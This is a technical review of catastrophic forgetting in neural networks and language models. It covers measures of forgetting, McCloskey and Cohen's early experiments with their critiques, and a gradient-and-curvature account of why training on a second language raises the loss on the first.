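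Forgetting is also harder to measure when a company keeps its training data private, because researchers cannot test the model on the original text. Han and colleagues can sample the training text for Pythia and for OLMo, another openly documented family, but for closed models they have to use a stand-in. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, also use a stand-in for Llama, whose training data Meta has not released. They measure forgetting by the model's accuracy on three benchmarks of science and general knowledge. A stand-in can distort the result in either direction. If the model never learned that kind of text well, it has less to forget. If the text was in the original training data, the model may have memorised some of it, and L_before will be too low.

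Marek and colleagues define forgetting as a change in the model's outputs on earlier data, which suggests a measure that needs no correct answers. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence compares the probabilities a model gave before training with those it gives afterwards:

KL = sum over all tokens *t* of p_before(t) × log(p_before(t) / p_after(t))

The KL divergence between the model's token probabilities before and after the switch is 0 when they are identical and grows as they move apart. If the original model wrote the test text itself, the expected rise in loss on that text equals the KL divergence, so a researcher without the training data could estimate forgetting by letting the model generate text before the switch. However, any change in the probabilities raises the divergence, including an improvement. Suppose three tokens have probabilities 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 before the switch and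 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 after it. The divergence is about 0.07 nats, but if the third token is the right one, the loss has fallen from 2.4 nats to 1.6.

### When the tests take place

Most work in continual learning tests a network only after it finishes each task. In *Continual Evaluation for Lifelong Learning*, De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022) tested after every update and found sharp drops that the usual tests had missed. Their networks classified images and used replay, which mixes some stored old examples into each new batch. In one experiment they divided 100 image classes into 20 tasks. At the end of training, average accuracy over all the tasks was about 33 per cent. The lowest accuracy each earlier task had reached since the network learned it averaged 0.5 per cent. The network had briefly lost almost everything about its earlier tasks and then recovered part of it. With a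 test only every 1,000 updates, the average low point appeared to be 3.6 per cent.

De Lange and colleagues call this the stability gap. In an experiment with rotated digits, they found that it widens as consecutive tasks become less alike. For language models it matters most when the second stage mixes L1 and L2, since L1 performance can drop and recover between two tests. Arnett and colleagues saved checkpoints often enough to catch such a drop in English grammar scores. Gogoulou and colleagues tested only at the end of each 35,000-step stage, so their results can't show whether English got worse for a while before Danish training improved it.

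After an abrupt switch, loss on the first language stays high, so a late test will detect the forgetting, but infrequent tests don't show exactly when it happened. For example, the grammar scores of Arnett and colleagues plateau at step 80,000, but the neighboring checkpoints are at steps 70,000 and 90,000, so the plateau's timing is uncertain by thousands of steps.

### What an average over tokens hides

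Common words make up much of a test text, so they weigh heavily in the average loss. Liao, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Forgetting in Large Language Model Pre-Training*, trained GPT-2 on one general collection of text and then on a larger one of a similar kind. Perplexity on the first collection fell during the second stage, although they had expected it to rise.

They then picked out names and other specific entities that were frequent in the first collection and rarer in the second. In one test, they gave the model the 32 tokens before an entity and checked whether the entity appeared in the next 32 tokens it generated. In another, they gave it 32 tokens ending with the entity and counted how many of the following 32 it reproduced. Scores on both tests fell sharply when training switched to the second collection and recovered slowly.

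Liao and colleagues conclude that perplexity underestimates forgetting. That is fair, but their model did become better at predicting the first collection overall, improving on most of the text while losing particular facts. They chose their entities because the second collection was unlikely to refresh the model's knowledge of them. A change of language is a much larger shift and shows up clearly in average loss. But the average doesn't show whether every English token became somewhat less likely or a minority became extremely unlikely. Reporting the loss separately for tokens that are common and tokens that are rare in L2 would distinguish these cases.

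### Grammar tests and tasks

BLiMP, the set of paired English sentences, tests the model zero-shot, with no further training, so it measures the model as L2 training left it. Guessing gives 50 per cent, so the distance above 50 matters more than the score itself. A fall from 80 to 65 per cent means that the model has lost half of its advantage over guessing.

BLiMP covers only English, so Arnett and colleagues could use it to track L1 grammar only in the models trained on English first, which were half of their abrupt-switch models. Similar sets exist for some other languages, sometimes under the same name, but Constantinescu and colleagues point out that they are different datasets whose scores can't be compared. BLiMP is also a weak measure of vocabulary, since a model might still prefer the grammatical sentence of each pair while giving both a tiny probability.

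GLUE scores reflect both what the model retained after the switch and what it relearned from each task's English examples. To separate the two, researchers would have to give the same extra training to a model that never had an L1 stage and compare the scores. Constantinescu and colleagues didn't include such a model.

### Relearning speed

Relearning is a nuisance in GLUE, but it can be a measure in its own right. In the 1880s the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus memorised lists of nonsense syllables, waited until he had forgotten them, and timed how long he took to learn them again. The time he saved showed that something had remained even when he could recall nothing:

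savings = 1 − (time to relearn / time to learn originally)

Forgetting can be measured by savings, the reduction in training a network needs to relearn something. If it needs 1,000 steps to learn something and 250 to relearn it, the savings are 75 per cent. Hetherington and Seidenberg brought the method to neural networks in 1989. Early experiments on catastrophic interference had scored old items only as right or wrong, but networks that failed on all of them could often relearn them very quickly. Later work found other cases in which networks could not relearn old items quickly.

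The time a model first took to learn a language is the wrong baseline for judging how quickly it relearns that language. A model trained on Icelandic but never on English will learn English faster than a network with random weights, because it has already learned how text in general behaves. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, which starts with bilingual models and then drops one language from training, therefore uses three comparison models: the bilingual model before it lost anything, which sets the level to recover; a model trained only on the kept language; and a model with random weights. The researchers train all the models on bilingual text for 10,000 steps and track their loss on the dropped language. Only a head start over the model that knew just the kept language counts as a trace of the dropped one.

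Savings can also be negative. In the same work's experiment with an artificial grammar, the simplest of the dropped rules took longer to relearn than to learn from scratch. Continued training had pushed the probability of those rules so low that the network first had to undo the suppression. Slow relearning is therefore weak evidence that a model has erased something. The result also depends on how much recovery counts as relearning. In the grammar experiment, the researchers counted the dropped rules as relearned when they reached 45 per cent of the model's choices, against 50 per cent in the original grammar. Publishing the whole loss curve, as the researchers planned for the languages, avoids having to choose a threshold.

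### Looking inside the model

Loss measures a model's outputs. To find out whether the model still represents L1 internally, researchers can train a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts some property of the text from the model's hidden activations. If the probe succeeds, the information is present, but a probe trained on L1 examples can learn a good deal by itself. In the artificial-grammar experiment, the researchers therefore trained their probe only on sequences that followed the kept rules and tested it on sequences that used the dropped rules. The probe could succeed only if the model still encoded the dropped rules in the same way as the kept ones.

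One test for natural languages needs no classifier. Researchers take 6,000 sentences, shuffle the words between the first and last in each, and compare the model's hidden states at the final word for the original and shuffled versions. If the two states are nearly identical, the model no longer distinguishes sentences from shuffled words.

Neither test shows that the model uses the information. To measure use, the same researchers replace the sentences before a target sentence with unrelated ones in the same language. If the loss on the target doesn't change, the context wasn't helping the model predict it. Arnett and colleagues also measure use, through structural priming. They check whether an L1 sentence such as "The cook shows a hat to the boxer" makes the same construction more likely in the L2 sentence that follows. A model can pass either test even if its L1 loss has risen sharply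 and it gives L1 words almost no probability, because it only has to read L1 and predict L2.

### Forgetting as lost training

Loss falls quickly early in training and slowly later, so a 0.2-nat rise in loss can mean very different amounts of lost training. Marek and colleagues convert the loss into a compute multiplier, the fraction of the original training the model would have needed to reach its present loss. A multiplier of 90 per cent means the model now predicts its old text as well as if it had trained on 10 per cent fewer tokens.

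To calculate the multiplier, researchers need the losses of similar models trained on different numbers of tokens. Suppose a model reaches 3.2 nats after a billion tokens of L1 and 3.0 after four billion. If L2 then raises the four-billion-token model's loss from 3.0 to 3.2, its multiplier is 25 per cent, and it has in effect lost the benefit of three billion tokens of training. Marek and colleagues applied the measure to a milder shift, from educational web pages to mathematics. They trained every model until it reached the same loss on the mathematics, so a model couldn't appear to forget less because it had learned less.

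Nobody has published a multiplier for an abrupt change of language, but the BLiMP grammar scores from Arnett and colleagues give a rough upper limit. The scores end below their level at step 10,000, less than a sixth of the way through English training, so the multiplier measured by BLiMP instead of loss is below 16 per cent. This is approximate, since a checkpoint from early in a long run may score differently from a model trained for only that many steps.

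The multiplier is easy to understand, and a developer can convert it into a monetary cost. But computing it requires checkpoints or extra models that few outsiders have, and it doesn't distinguish between models with equal losses. A model that has forgotten English might have the same English loss as one that has barely begun to learn it, yet the two might learn English at very different speeds with further training.

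### What to report for a language switch

A team that trains models on English and then Icelandic, and wants other researchers to be able to use its results, would give every model the same tokenizer and report the number of characters and tokens in the English test text. It would run a language detector over the Icelandic corpus and either remove the English or report how much there is. It would measure English and Icelandic loss at the same checkpoints, closely spaced after the switch, and report both losses at the switch, when English loss peaks, and at the end of training.

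Two more models would serve as references. One would train on the languages in the opposite order, giving an Icelandic-only model halfway through its run, and the other would train on the same text with the languages interleaved from the start. A grammar test without extra training would show whether the switch had changed more than the model's tendency to predict English. The team would then train the switched model and the Icelandic-only model on English and plot both learning curves.

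An ideal study would also repeat every run, because results can vary widely with the random seed. When Han and colleagues tried one remedy on the same model with six seeds, the share of forgetting it removed ranged from 4.6 to 46.6 per cent. None of the main studies of an abrupt switch between written languages does everything an ideal study would. Gogoulou and colleagues included reference models but did not test within a stage. Arnett and colleagues tested at close intervals and in both language orders, but they used a different tokenizer for each model and ran each model only once. Constantinescu and colleagues included an interleaved comparison and per-character scores, but used a single configuration to measure how English is forgotten. Computing time is not a serious obstacle at this scale. All sixteen of Arnett and colleagues' models took about 512 hours on one graphics card, so three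 runs of each would take about two months.

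## McCloskey and Cohen's account of catastrophic interference

McCloskey and Cohen came to the problem from research on human memory. In the 1980s many psychologists modelled memory with connectionist networks, small neural networks that keep everything they learn in one set of weights. They usually trained a network on all its material together, in random order, whereas people often learn one thing and then another. McCloskey and Cohen tested what happens when a network also learns in sequence, and published the results in 1989 as a chapter of *The Psychology of Learning and Motivation*. Psychologists already knew that new learning disturbs old learning in these networks, but McCloskey and Cohen thought the field had neglected the problem because people described it as mild or easy to avoid.

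Their networks have three layers of units, and each unit holds a number, its activation, between 0 and 1. The input units hold the question and the output units hold the answer. The hidden units lie between them. One set of weights determines their activations from the input, and a second set determines the output from those activations. Like today's language models, the networks learned by backpropagation, an efficient way to calculate the gradient for every weight in a layered network.

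### The ones and the twos

In the first experiment, a network learned to add. Hetherington and Seidenberg (1989), who rebuilt the network, describe it in detail in *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?*. It had 28 input units, 50 hidden units and 24 output units, with about 2,700 weights in total. Twelve input units represented each of the two digits, and four represented the operation. Twelve output units represented the tens column of the answer, and twelve represented the ones column. Each digit switched on three neighbouring units out of its twelve. For example, the digit 1 switched on units 2 to 4, and the digit 2 switched on units 3 to 5.

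McCloskey and Cohen first trained the network on the "ones" facts, the 17 sums of digits from 1 to 9 in which at least one number is a 1. After about 35 passes through the set, every output unit was within 0.1 of its target. They then trained it on the 17 "twos" facts, testing it on the ones facts along the way. They counted an answer as correct if the output was closer to the pattern for the right number than to the pattern for any other.

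Hetherington and Seidenberg repeated the experiment with 16 facts in each set and no overlap between the sets, and averaged the results of five runs. The table gives the percentage of ones facts that the networks still got right.

| Passes through the twos | McCloskey and Cohen | Hetherington and Seidenberg |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 57 | 54 |
| 2 | 30 | not reported |
| 5 | 20 | 18 |
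| 10 | 1 | not reported |
| 15 | 0 | not reported |

McCloskey and Cohen's two sets of addition facts, the ones and the twos, both included 1 + 2 and 2 + 1. The network got worse even at these during the first passes through the twos, although it was still training on them. A network of the same design learned all the single-digit sums when it trained on them in random order, so the design had enough capacity for both sets.

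The coding of the digits helps explain the damage. The inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 3 share six of their seven active units, and the correct outputs, 04 and 05, differ in only two of 24 units. If the network has learned that 1 + 3 is 4 and then trains on 2 + 3, its first answer is close to 4. Backpropagation corrects this by lowering one output unit and raising another. Most of the weights it changes also affect the answer to 1 + 3, so that answer moves towards 5 as well. This fits McCloskey and Cohen's finding that the network's answers to the ones problems were often closer to a wrong number than to the right one. When the two sums alternate in training, each corrects the damage from the other, until the network relies on the few input units that differ between them.

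### Two lists of word pairs

The second experiment copied a 1959 study of human memory by the psychologists Barnes and Underwood. Their subjects learned eight pairs, each a nonsense syllable and an adjective, such as "dax" and "regal", until they got every pair right. They then learned a second list with the same syllables and new adjectives. By the time they knew more than 90 per cent of the second list, they could recall about half of the first. Control groups showed that time alone did not explain this forgetting, known as retroactive interference. Psychologists call the design A-B, A-C, where A is the syllable, B the old adjective and C the new one.

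McCloskey and Cohen gave their network the syllable and a pattern marking which list to answer from, so it could in principle keep the lists apart. When they trained it on both lists together, it learned every pair. When they trained it on the first list and then the second, it recalled almost none of the first list after an amount of training that left people recalling about 50 per cent. It lost the first list before it gave any correct answers on the second. When tested on the first list, it tended to produce something like the adjective from the second.

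McLaren (1993), in *APECS*, trained a miniature version with two syllables and examined the weights. During the second list, the right answer for "dax" is always "keen", so the network learns to suppress "regal" whenever it is given "dax". The first-list marker never appears during this training, so the network doesn't learn to limit the suppression to the second list. After training, the network answered "keen" when given "dax" with the first-list marker.

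When McLaren alternated the lists, the network learned weights that worked for both. One such solution uses a hidden unit that becomes active only when the first-list marker and "dax" appear together. The unit's activation stays near zero throughout the second list, so backpropagation hardly changes its outgoing weights. Weights that would protect the first list therefore exist, but training on that list alone doesn't push the network toward them.

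### Five remedies and three conclusions

McCloskey and Cohen tried to reduce the interference in their second network by changing the number of hidden units, changing the learning rate, and continuing to train on the first list long after the network had learned it. They also froze some of the weights, and they tried targets of 0 and 1 in place of 0.1 and 0.9. None of these brought the network close to human performance. They drew three conclusions:

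1. At least some interference will occur whenever new learning alters weights that represent old learning.
2. The more new learning there is, the greater the disruption.
3. In backpropagation networks the interference is catastrophic when learning is sequential, and it is not when the network learns everything together.

Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found much the same with a different task. In a recognition experiment, people study a list and then say whether a given item was on it. Ratcliff's networks studied items in sequence and learned to reproduce each one at their output, so that a close copy counted as recognition. They quickly forgot items they had learned well. With more training, their ability to tell studied items from new ones fell, or rose and fell irregularly, whereas people get better at this the longer they study. The networks retained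 items learned in groups better than items learned singly, but the loss was still large, and extra hidden units did not help.

### Why shared weights both generalise and interfere

A lookup table stores each fact separately, so adding one cannot damage another, but the table has no answer for a case it has not stored. A network trained by backpropagation stores each fact across many weights, and each weight helps store many facts. This lets the network answer questions it was not trained on, but it also means that training on one fact changes its answers to others. Kortge (1990), in *Episodic Memory in Connectionist Networks*, describes interference and generalisation as the same effect. Learning one pattern changes the output for another, and we call the change generalisation if it helps and interference if it hurts.

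Catastrophic interference is an instance of the stability-plasticity dilemma, a term from the work of Stephen Grossberg and Gail Carpenter. Any system that learns must be plastic enough to take in something new and stable enough to keep what it has already learned. Lookup tables are at the stable end of this range, and standard backpropagation networks are near the plastic end.

In *Using Semi-Distributed Representations to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Connectionist Networks*, French (1991) made the explanation more exact and proposed that two inputs interfere in proportion to the overlap between the hidden activations they produce. The overlap is the smaller of the two activations at each hidden unit, averaged over the units. If one input gives (0.2, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1) and another gives (0.2, 0.0, 1.0, 0.2), the overlap is (0.2 + 0.0 + 0.9 + 0.1) / 4 = 0.3. If they give (1, 0, 0, 0) and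 (0, 0, 1, 0), the overlap is zero, and training on one does not change the output for the other.

French tested this by forcing networks to use fewer hidden units for each input. At each step, the method slightly raised the activation of the most active units, lowered that of the others, and adjusted the weights to match. A network with eight hidden units learned eleven associations and then a twelfth, and French counted how many training cycles the network needed to relearn one of the first eleven.

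| Hidden units raised | Cycles to relearn |
|---|---|
| none (standard backpropagation) | 330 |
| one | 81 |
| two | 53 |
| three | 175 |
| four | 326 |

French stopped every run at 500 cycles, so the true averages may be higher where relearning was slow. Overlap between the hidden activations followed roughly the same curve, which supports the account, although the networks were very small. French acknowledged in *Catastrophic interference in connectionist networks*, presented at a workshop two years later, that the method also stopped working on large data sets. If only one or two units may be active, the network can form few distinct patterns.

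At the same workshop, French added a second condition. Forgetting is worst when hidden activations overlap heavily and the network's answer to the new item is also badly wrong. If the network already answers the new item correctly, overlap does no harm because there is nothing to correct.

French expected that less overlap would reduce a network's ability to generalise. Stephan Lewandowsky found that the effect depends on the method. Networks that used French's technique generalised as well as before, while those that kept the hidden units from responding to the same inputs did worse.

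### Does fast relearning make the loss less serious?

Hetherington and Seidenberg accepted the result but disputed its importance. After training their network on the ones and then the twos, they retrained it on the ones mixed with a new set, the threes. Its score on the ones rose from 12.5 per cent to 86.3 per cent after three passes and 97.5 per cent after five. They concluded that the network had kept much of what it seemed to have lost.

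Over the first five passes the network did about as well on the threes, which it had never trained on, as on the ones, so some of the fast recovery came from knowing how to add in general. Over the first 25 passes it did better on the ones by a statistically reliable margin, while a network trained on both sets from the beginning showed no difference between them. So the retrained network had kept a modest trace of the ones.

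They also gave an example from reading. They took a network that had learned to pronounce 2,897 one-syllable English words and trained it for 20 more trials on "pint" alone. Its error on "tint", which has the same spelling pattern but a different vowel sound, went up. Two further trials on "tint" brought the error below its original level.

Hetherington and Seidenberg objected mainly to McCloskey and Cohen's training schedule. Children do not learn all the ones problems and then all the twos, because textbooks keep mixing old problems with new. Hetherington and Seidenberg trained a network in five overlapping stages, fading in each new set of problems while fading out the earlier ones. Accuracy on the ones problems dipped slightly as each new set came in, then recovered. After the ones problems had left training, the network went through 2,730 trials on other problems and still got 91 per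 cent of the ones problems right.

That is strong evidence against the claim that networks must forget whatever they are no longer trained on. Part of the protection may come from the later training, which still included sums with twos, threes, fours and fives. A network that can do all of those may need little special knowledge to do the ones. The finding does not change the effect of strict blocks, though, and an abrupt switch from one language to another is a strict block. Whether strict blocks are a realistic picture of childhood does not matter if a developer actually trains the model that way. None of the three common language schedules has fading stages, since each either removes L1 all at once or keeps it to the end.

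### Is the learning rule to blame?

Kortge attributed the interference to backpropagation, not to shared weights themselves. Gradient descent changes the weights in the direction that reduces the current error fastest. But half of all possible directions reduce the error to some extent, and one that reduces it more slowly might do less damage to previously learned items.

Kortge's "novelty rule" picks such a direction for networks that learn to reproduce their input. The difference between the input and the network's copy of it shows which parts of the input are new to the network, and the rule bases its weight changes mainly on those parts. Kortge tested it on lists of 15 patterns, with the network learning each pattern to a set standard before starting the next.

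With random patterns, ordinary backpropagation forgot much less than it had in Ratcliff's experiments. Kortge attributed this to larger starting weights and a different activation function. Bigger networks forgot even less, so interference might almost vanish in a large enough network. Ratcliff's second problem also depended on the starting weights. With larger ones, more training generally made it easier to tell old items from new.

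The results changed when the patterns resembled one another. Kortge made each one by flipping each element of a single pattern with a probability of 25 per cent. A network with four times as many hidden units now forgot at least as much as the small one, and raising the starting weights did not help either. A network trained with the novelty rule still forgot very little.

Kortge showed that shared weights do not make catastrophic interference inevitable. This corrects McCloskey and Cohen if we read them as condemning the architecture. The result matters less for language models, which train by gradient descent. The novelty rule does not transfer to them directly, because they predict the next token instead of copying their input, and it is also slower for each pattern. McLaren's APECS, another alternative to standard backpropagation, sets aside a hidden unit for each pair and then raises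 that unit's threshold so that later training does not change it. APECS recalled both lists, but it needs separate units for arbitrary pairs, and most of what a language model learns is not arbitrary.

Kortge's result for similar patterns may also explain why increasing the size of language models has done so little to prevent forgetting. Texts in two languages share much structure, so their patterns are not random with respect to each other. In Gogoulou and colleagues' experiments, the largest model lost about as much English as the smallest when training switched to Icelandic.

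### Prior training

The most optimistic reply was McRae and Hetherington's 1993 paper, *Catastrophic Interference is Eliminated in Pretrained Networks*. Networks in the early experiments began with random weights, whereas people come to any task knowing a great deal. If a network first trains on a random sample from a domain with a lot of regularity, such as English words, it learns the regularities. A new word from the same domain then fits what the network already knows, so learning it requires only small changes. According to French's workshop report, earlier knowledge reduces overlap by leading the network to represent new items more distinctly from one another, and interference "may be virtually eliminated".

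A language model pretrained on a billion tokens of English still loses its English after an abrupt switch to Greek. McRae and Hetherington's finding that pretraining prevents catastrophic interference does not extend to this case, because they drew the pretraining sample and the later items from the same domain, and English text is not a sample of Greek.

Where the domain stays the same, recent results agree with them. Liao and colleagues moved a model's training between two similar collections of text, and the model lost particular facts but not its general ability to predict the first collection. The equivalent test for two languages would begin with a model trained on both. Khelli and colleagues' labelling experiment comes closest, because their model already knew many languages. Its final score was clearly below that of joint training but far from a collapse.

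### What carries over to a change of language

McCloskey and Cohen's third conclusion carries over best to language models. Constantinescu and colleagues' abrupt and interleaved schedules contain the same text, so the order of training must have caused the damage to English, as it did with the sums. Some second languages still harm the first more than others, so the amount of damage also depends on content.

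The second conclusion, that more new learning does more harm, holds only up to a point. In the models of Arnett and colleagues, English grammar scores stopped falling well before the end of L2 training, probably because the training had already destroyed most of what it could. The network that learned the twos showed the same pattern over 15 passes.

In both settings, long training on the first task did not protect it from being forgotten. French noted that a network trained 1,000 times on an association forgets it as quickly as one trained 100 times, and the extended L1 training of Constantinescu and colleagues did not prevent substantial forgetting. English text is recognizable as English, just as the context marker identified the first list, so a language model has the information it needs to keep its languages apart. But training on L2 alone does not reward the model for using that information.

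The comparison is weaker in what it measures. McCloskey and Cohen tested the network on the same items it had trained on, 17 sums or a handful of word pairs, and scored each answer as right or wrong. A language model's held-out loss is measured on text it did not train on, and it varies continuously. A score of zero in their tests does not mean that nothing remains, because an answer is wrong as soon as the output is slightly closer to another number's pattern than to the correct one. The share of its English training that a language model loses is a different kind of quantity, so we can't tell whether it forgot more than the adding network.

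GPT-2 also has roughly 46,000 times as many weights as the network that learned to add. It was trained on most of its text only a few times, while the adding network was trained on the same 17 sums dozens of times, until it got them all right. The conclusions from the small network did transfer in outline, though they might easily not have. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), a review of the field, cites McCloskey and Cohen for a weakness that modern deep networks still have. But Hetherington and Seidenberg were right to warn that toy problems are a poor basis for general principles, a warning they also applied to their own simulations.

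The language results are harder for French's overlap account to explain. It predicts the worst interference where the inputs are alike and the answers differ, as in the A-B, A-C lists. English and Greek inputs look very different, yet Greek harmed English the most in Arnett and colleagues' experiment. Similar languages may interfere less because similar contexts often call for similar next words, which leaves little to correct. That does not explain why a very different language does so much damage. The hidden activations for English and Greek text might overlap even though the tokens do not.

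The other possibility lies at the output, where McLaren's network had learned to suppress "regal". When a language model trains on Greek text, each position likewise lowers the scores of the English tokens, whatever the input.

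## How weight updates for one language raise the loss on another

French's two conditions for interference are overlapping hidden activations and a large error on the new item. Both also appear when we calculate how one training step on the second language changes the loss on the first. The calculation works for a network of any size.

### One training step

Call the gradient of the L1 loss g₁ and the gradient of the L2 loss g₂. A gradient-descent step of size s on L2 text changes the weights by d = −s × g₂. If the change is small, we can estimate its effect with a Taylor expansion, which approximates a curve near a point from its slope and curvature there:

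change in L1 loss ≈ g₁·d + ½ d′Hd

The slope term, g₁·d, multiplies g₁ and d entry by entry and adds up the products. In the curvature term, H is the Hessian of the L1 loss, a table of how the slope for each weight changes when any other weight moves. The number d′Hd measures how sharply L1 loss bends upwards in the direction of the change. Putting the step in place of d gives

change in L1 loss ≈ −s (g₁·g₂) + ½ s² (g₂′Hg₂)

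A small gradient step on the second language (L2) raises the loss on the first (L1) if the gradients of the two losses, g₁ for L1 and g₂ for L2, point in opposing directions, making g₁·g₂ negative. If they point in similar directions, g₁·g₂ is positive and the step lowers the L1 loss too.

Long training on L1 removes most of the slope term, because gradient descent moves the weights until the slope of the L1 loss is close to zero. This leaves the curvature term, ½ d′Hd, where d is the weight change from an L2 step and H is the Hessian of the L1 loss. Curvature cannot be negative at a minimum, so a small L2 step either raises the L1 loss or leaves it unchanged. More L1 training brings the weights closer to the minimum but doesn't necessarily make the loss around it flatter.

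In *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning*, Mirzadeh, Pascanu and colleagues (2020) dropped the slope term from this analysis and derived an approximate upper limit on forgetting, ½ λ|d|², where λ is the largest curvature in any direction and |d| is the length of the weight change. They tested it on small networks that classified images of digits, with the pixels scrambled differently for each task. Training methods that favour flat minima cut forgetting of the first task from 19.4 to 1.6 on their scale when used for both tasks, to 4.8 when used for the first task alone, and to 12.5 when used for the second alone.

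Forgetting depends on the weight change d as well as on curvature. *Behavioral Experiments for Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting* (2021) kept the first task fixed and found that forgetting still varied a great deal with the choice of second task. This fits the formula because d comes from the L2 text, and Danish and Icelandic move the weights in different directions. The formula also holds however the weights were changed. *Why Zeroth-Order Adaptation May Forget Less* (2026) uses it to compare ordinary training with a method that estimates gradients by trial and error. With Adam, we have to use the actual weight change for d, because Adam's step is not simply −s × g₂.

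If many steps move the weights in the same direction, the slope term grows in proportion to the number of steps and the curvature term in proportion to the square of that number. Halving the step size and doubling the number of steps therefore leaves the weights in about the same place, which fits Marek and colleagues' finding that lowering the learning rate brings diminishing returns.

### Four tokens

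We can follow the whole process in a model that ignores context and has a vocabulary of two English and two French tokens. It stores one score per token, so it gives the same probabilities at every position. After training on English, it gives each English token a probability of 0.49 and each French token 0.01. If the two English tokens are equally common in English text, the English loss is 0.71, close to the minimum of 0.69.

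Now we train it on French alone, with both French tokens equally common, in steps of size 1 on the scores. The gradient for each score is, as before, the predicted probability minus the target:

| | English 1 | English 2 | French 1 | French 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Target | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.49 | −0.49 | −0.49 |

The first step lowers both English scores by 0.49 and raises both French scores by 0.49. Repeating the calculation gives the following.

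| French steps | Probability of each English token | Probability of each French token | English loss | French loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.490 | 0.010 | 0.71 | 4.61 |
| 1 | 0.474 | 0.026 | 0.75 | 3.66 |
| 2 | 0.438 | 0.062 | 0.82 | 2.79 |
| 3 | 0.374 | 0.126 | 0.98 | 2.07 |
| 4 | 0.292 | 0.208 | 1.23 | 1.57 |
| 5 | 0.220 | 0.280 | 1.52 | 1.27 |
| 10 | 0.078 | 0.422 | 2.55 | 0.86 |

The English scores fall even though no French example mentions an English token.

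### How far the approximation holds

The Taylor expansion closely approximates the rise in English loss after the first step. The English gradient is not quite zero, because the model gives each English token a probability of 0.49 instead of 0.50, so the slope term adds 0.020 nats. The curvature term adds 0.009, for a total of 0.029 nats, compared with an actual rise of 0.033.

Over all five steps, the expansion predicts a rise of 0.25 nats, but the true rise is 0.80, because the expansion uses the curvature at the moment of the switch and the curvature then grows. For scores that feed a softmax, d′Hd equals the variance of the score changes, weighted by the model's probabilities. At the start, nearly all the probability is on the English tokens, whose scores all change by the same amount, so the variance is small. As probability spreads to French, the curvature along the same direction grows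 to about thirteen times its starting value.

In *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?*, Kwapong (2026) measured the slope and curvature terms in small image classifiers, twenty steps into training on a second task. The slope term accounted for 10 to 35 per cent of the estimated damage when a network had learned the first task well, and up to 57 per cent in a network that had reached only 78 per cent accuracy on it. The usual argument that only curvature matters is therefore safest for a model that has finished learning L1. A language model that has trained on a billion tokens usually has not, because its L1 loss would still be falling if L1 training continued.

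Kwapong stored the slope and curvature of the loss at the end of the first task and tried to predict forgetting from them. This worked well when each task had its own outputs and forgetting was slow. When the tasks shared their outputs, accuracy on the first of two digit-recognition tasks fell by 35 percentage points on average, compared with 1.3 with separate outputs, and the stored values soon became outdated on two of the three sets of images. Recording the curvature in 100 directions instead of 20 barely helped. A language model uses one output layer for both languages, so it is more likely to forget quickly.

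In language models, predictions from gradients and curvature also get worse as the weights move further. Sweeney (2026), in *The Geometry of Sequential Learning*, used them to predict which order of training on two datasets would give the lower loss on a third. With instruction data, the predictions were right 98 per cent of the time after one step on each dataset and 73 per cent after twenty, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Training after an abrupt switch of language continues for tens of thousands of steps, so gradients and curvature at the switch can explain why L1 loss starts to rise, but not where it ends up.

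### Adding context

The four-token model has to forget because it gives the same probabilities in every context. For an equal mixture of English and French, the best it can do is give every token a probability of 0.25, for a loss of 1.39 in both languages. In real text, the preceding tokens usually reveal the language, so a model that uses them can give different probabilities for each language.

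Suppose each token's score is now the sum of two numbers, one that applies in every context and one that applies only in contexts of the current language. The model has four shared numbers, four for English contexts and four for French. It can do well in both languages if the shared numbers are all zero, the English numbers favour the English tokens, and the French numbers favour the French tokens. Large enough English and French numbers bring the loss in both languages down to 0.71, and larger ones bring it as close to 0.69 as we like.

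Interleaved training reaches this solution. An English example raises the shared scores of the English tokens, and a French example lowers them. When each training step contains equal amounts of both languages, these changes cancel and only the language-specific numbers keep growing.

In a model with some weights shared by both languages and a separate set for each, English training changes the shared and English weights equally. When English loss reaches 0.71, the shared weights therefore hold half of what the model has learned, and the model gives English tokens a combined probability of 87.5 per cent in French contexts. After an abrupt switch, French training corrects this by changing the shared and French weights equally. By the time French loss has fallen to 0.71, English loss has risen to 1.01. Without shared weights, English loss would not have changed.

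Training on French raises the loss on English because the two languages share weights and there are no English examples to correct changes that make English predictions worse. The English and French data do not conflict here, since they never have different correct answers for the same context.

The same argument applies to real languages. A combined model could give every passage the average of the probabilities that the best possible English model and the best possible Icelandic model assign to it. An English passage would then get at least half the probability it had from the English model, so its total loss would rise by at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Over a sequence of 128 tokens, the length Arnett and colleagues use, that is about 0.005 nats per token. By comparison, switching to Icelandic raised the English loss of Gogoulou and colleagues' smallest model by 0.98.

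This shows that the two languages are compatible, but not that a particular network has room for both. The interleaved models of Constantinescu and colleagues suggest that networks of GPT-2's size have room for some pairs. Marek and colleagues found that a network can run out of room after enough training. They trained small models on English and then on Spanish, with a penalty for changing their English predictions. A model that had trained on 20 tokens of text per weight improved in Spanish without getting worse in English. A model that had trained on 17,000 tokens per weight could improve in one language only by getting worse in the other. The models of Arnett and colleagues had seen between eight and nine tokens of L1 per weight at the switch, which is far closer to the first case, so a lack of capacity probably explains little of their forgetting.

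### Do the gradients of two languages conflict?

For the output weights, the gradient at one position is the list of errors, predicted minus target, multiplied by the hidden activations *h*. The dot product of the gradients from an English position and a Greek position therefore splits into two factors:

g₁·g₂ = (errors₁·errors₂) × (h₁·h₂)

The first factor is zero if the model already predicts the Greek text correctly, and the second is zero if the hidden activations don't overlap. These are French's two conditions. The gradient of every other weight matrix has the same form, with the matrix's input in place of *h* and the backpropagated error in place of the output error.

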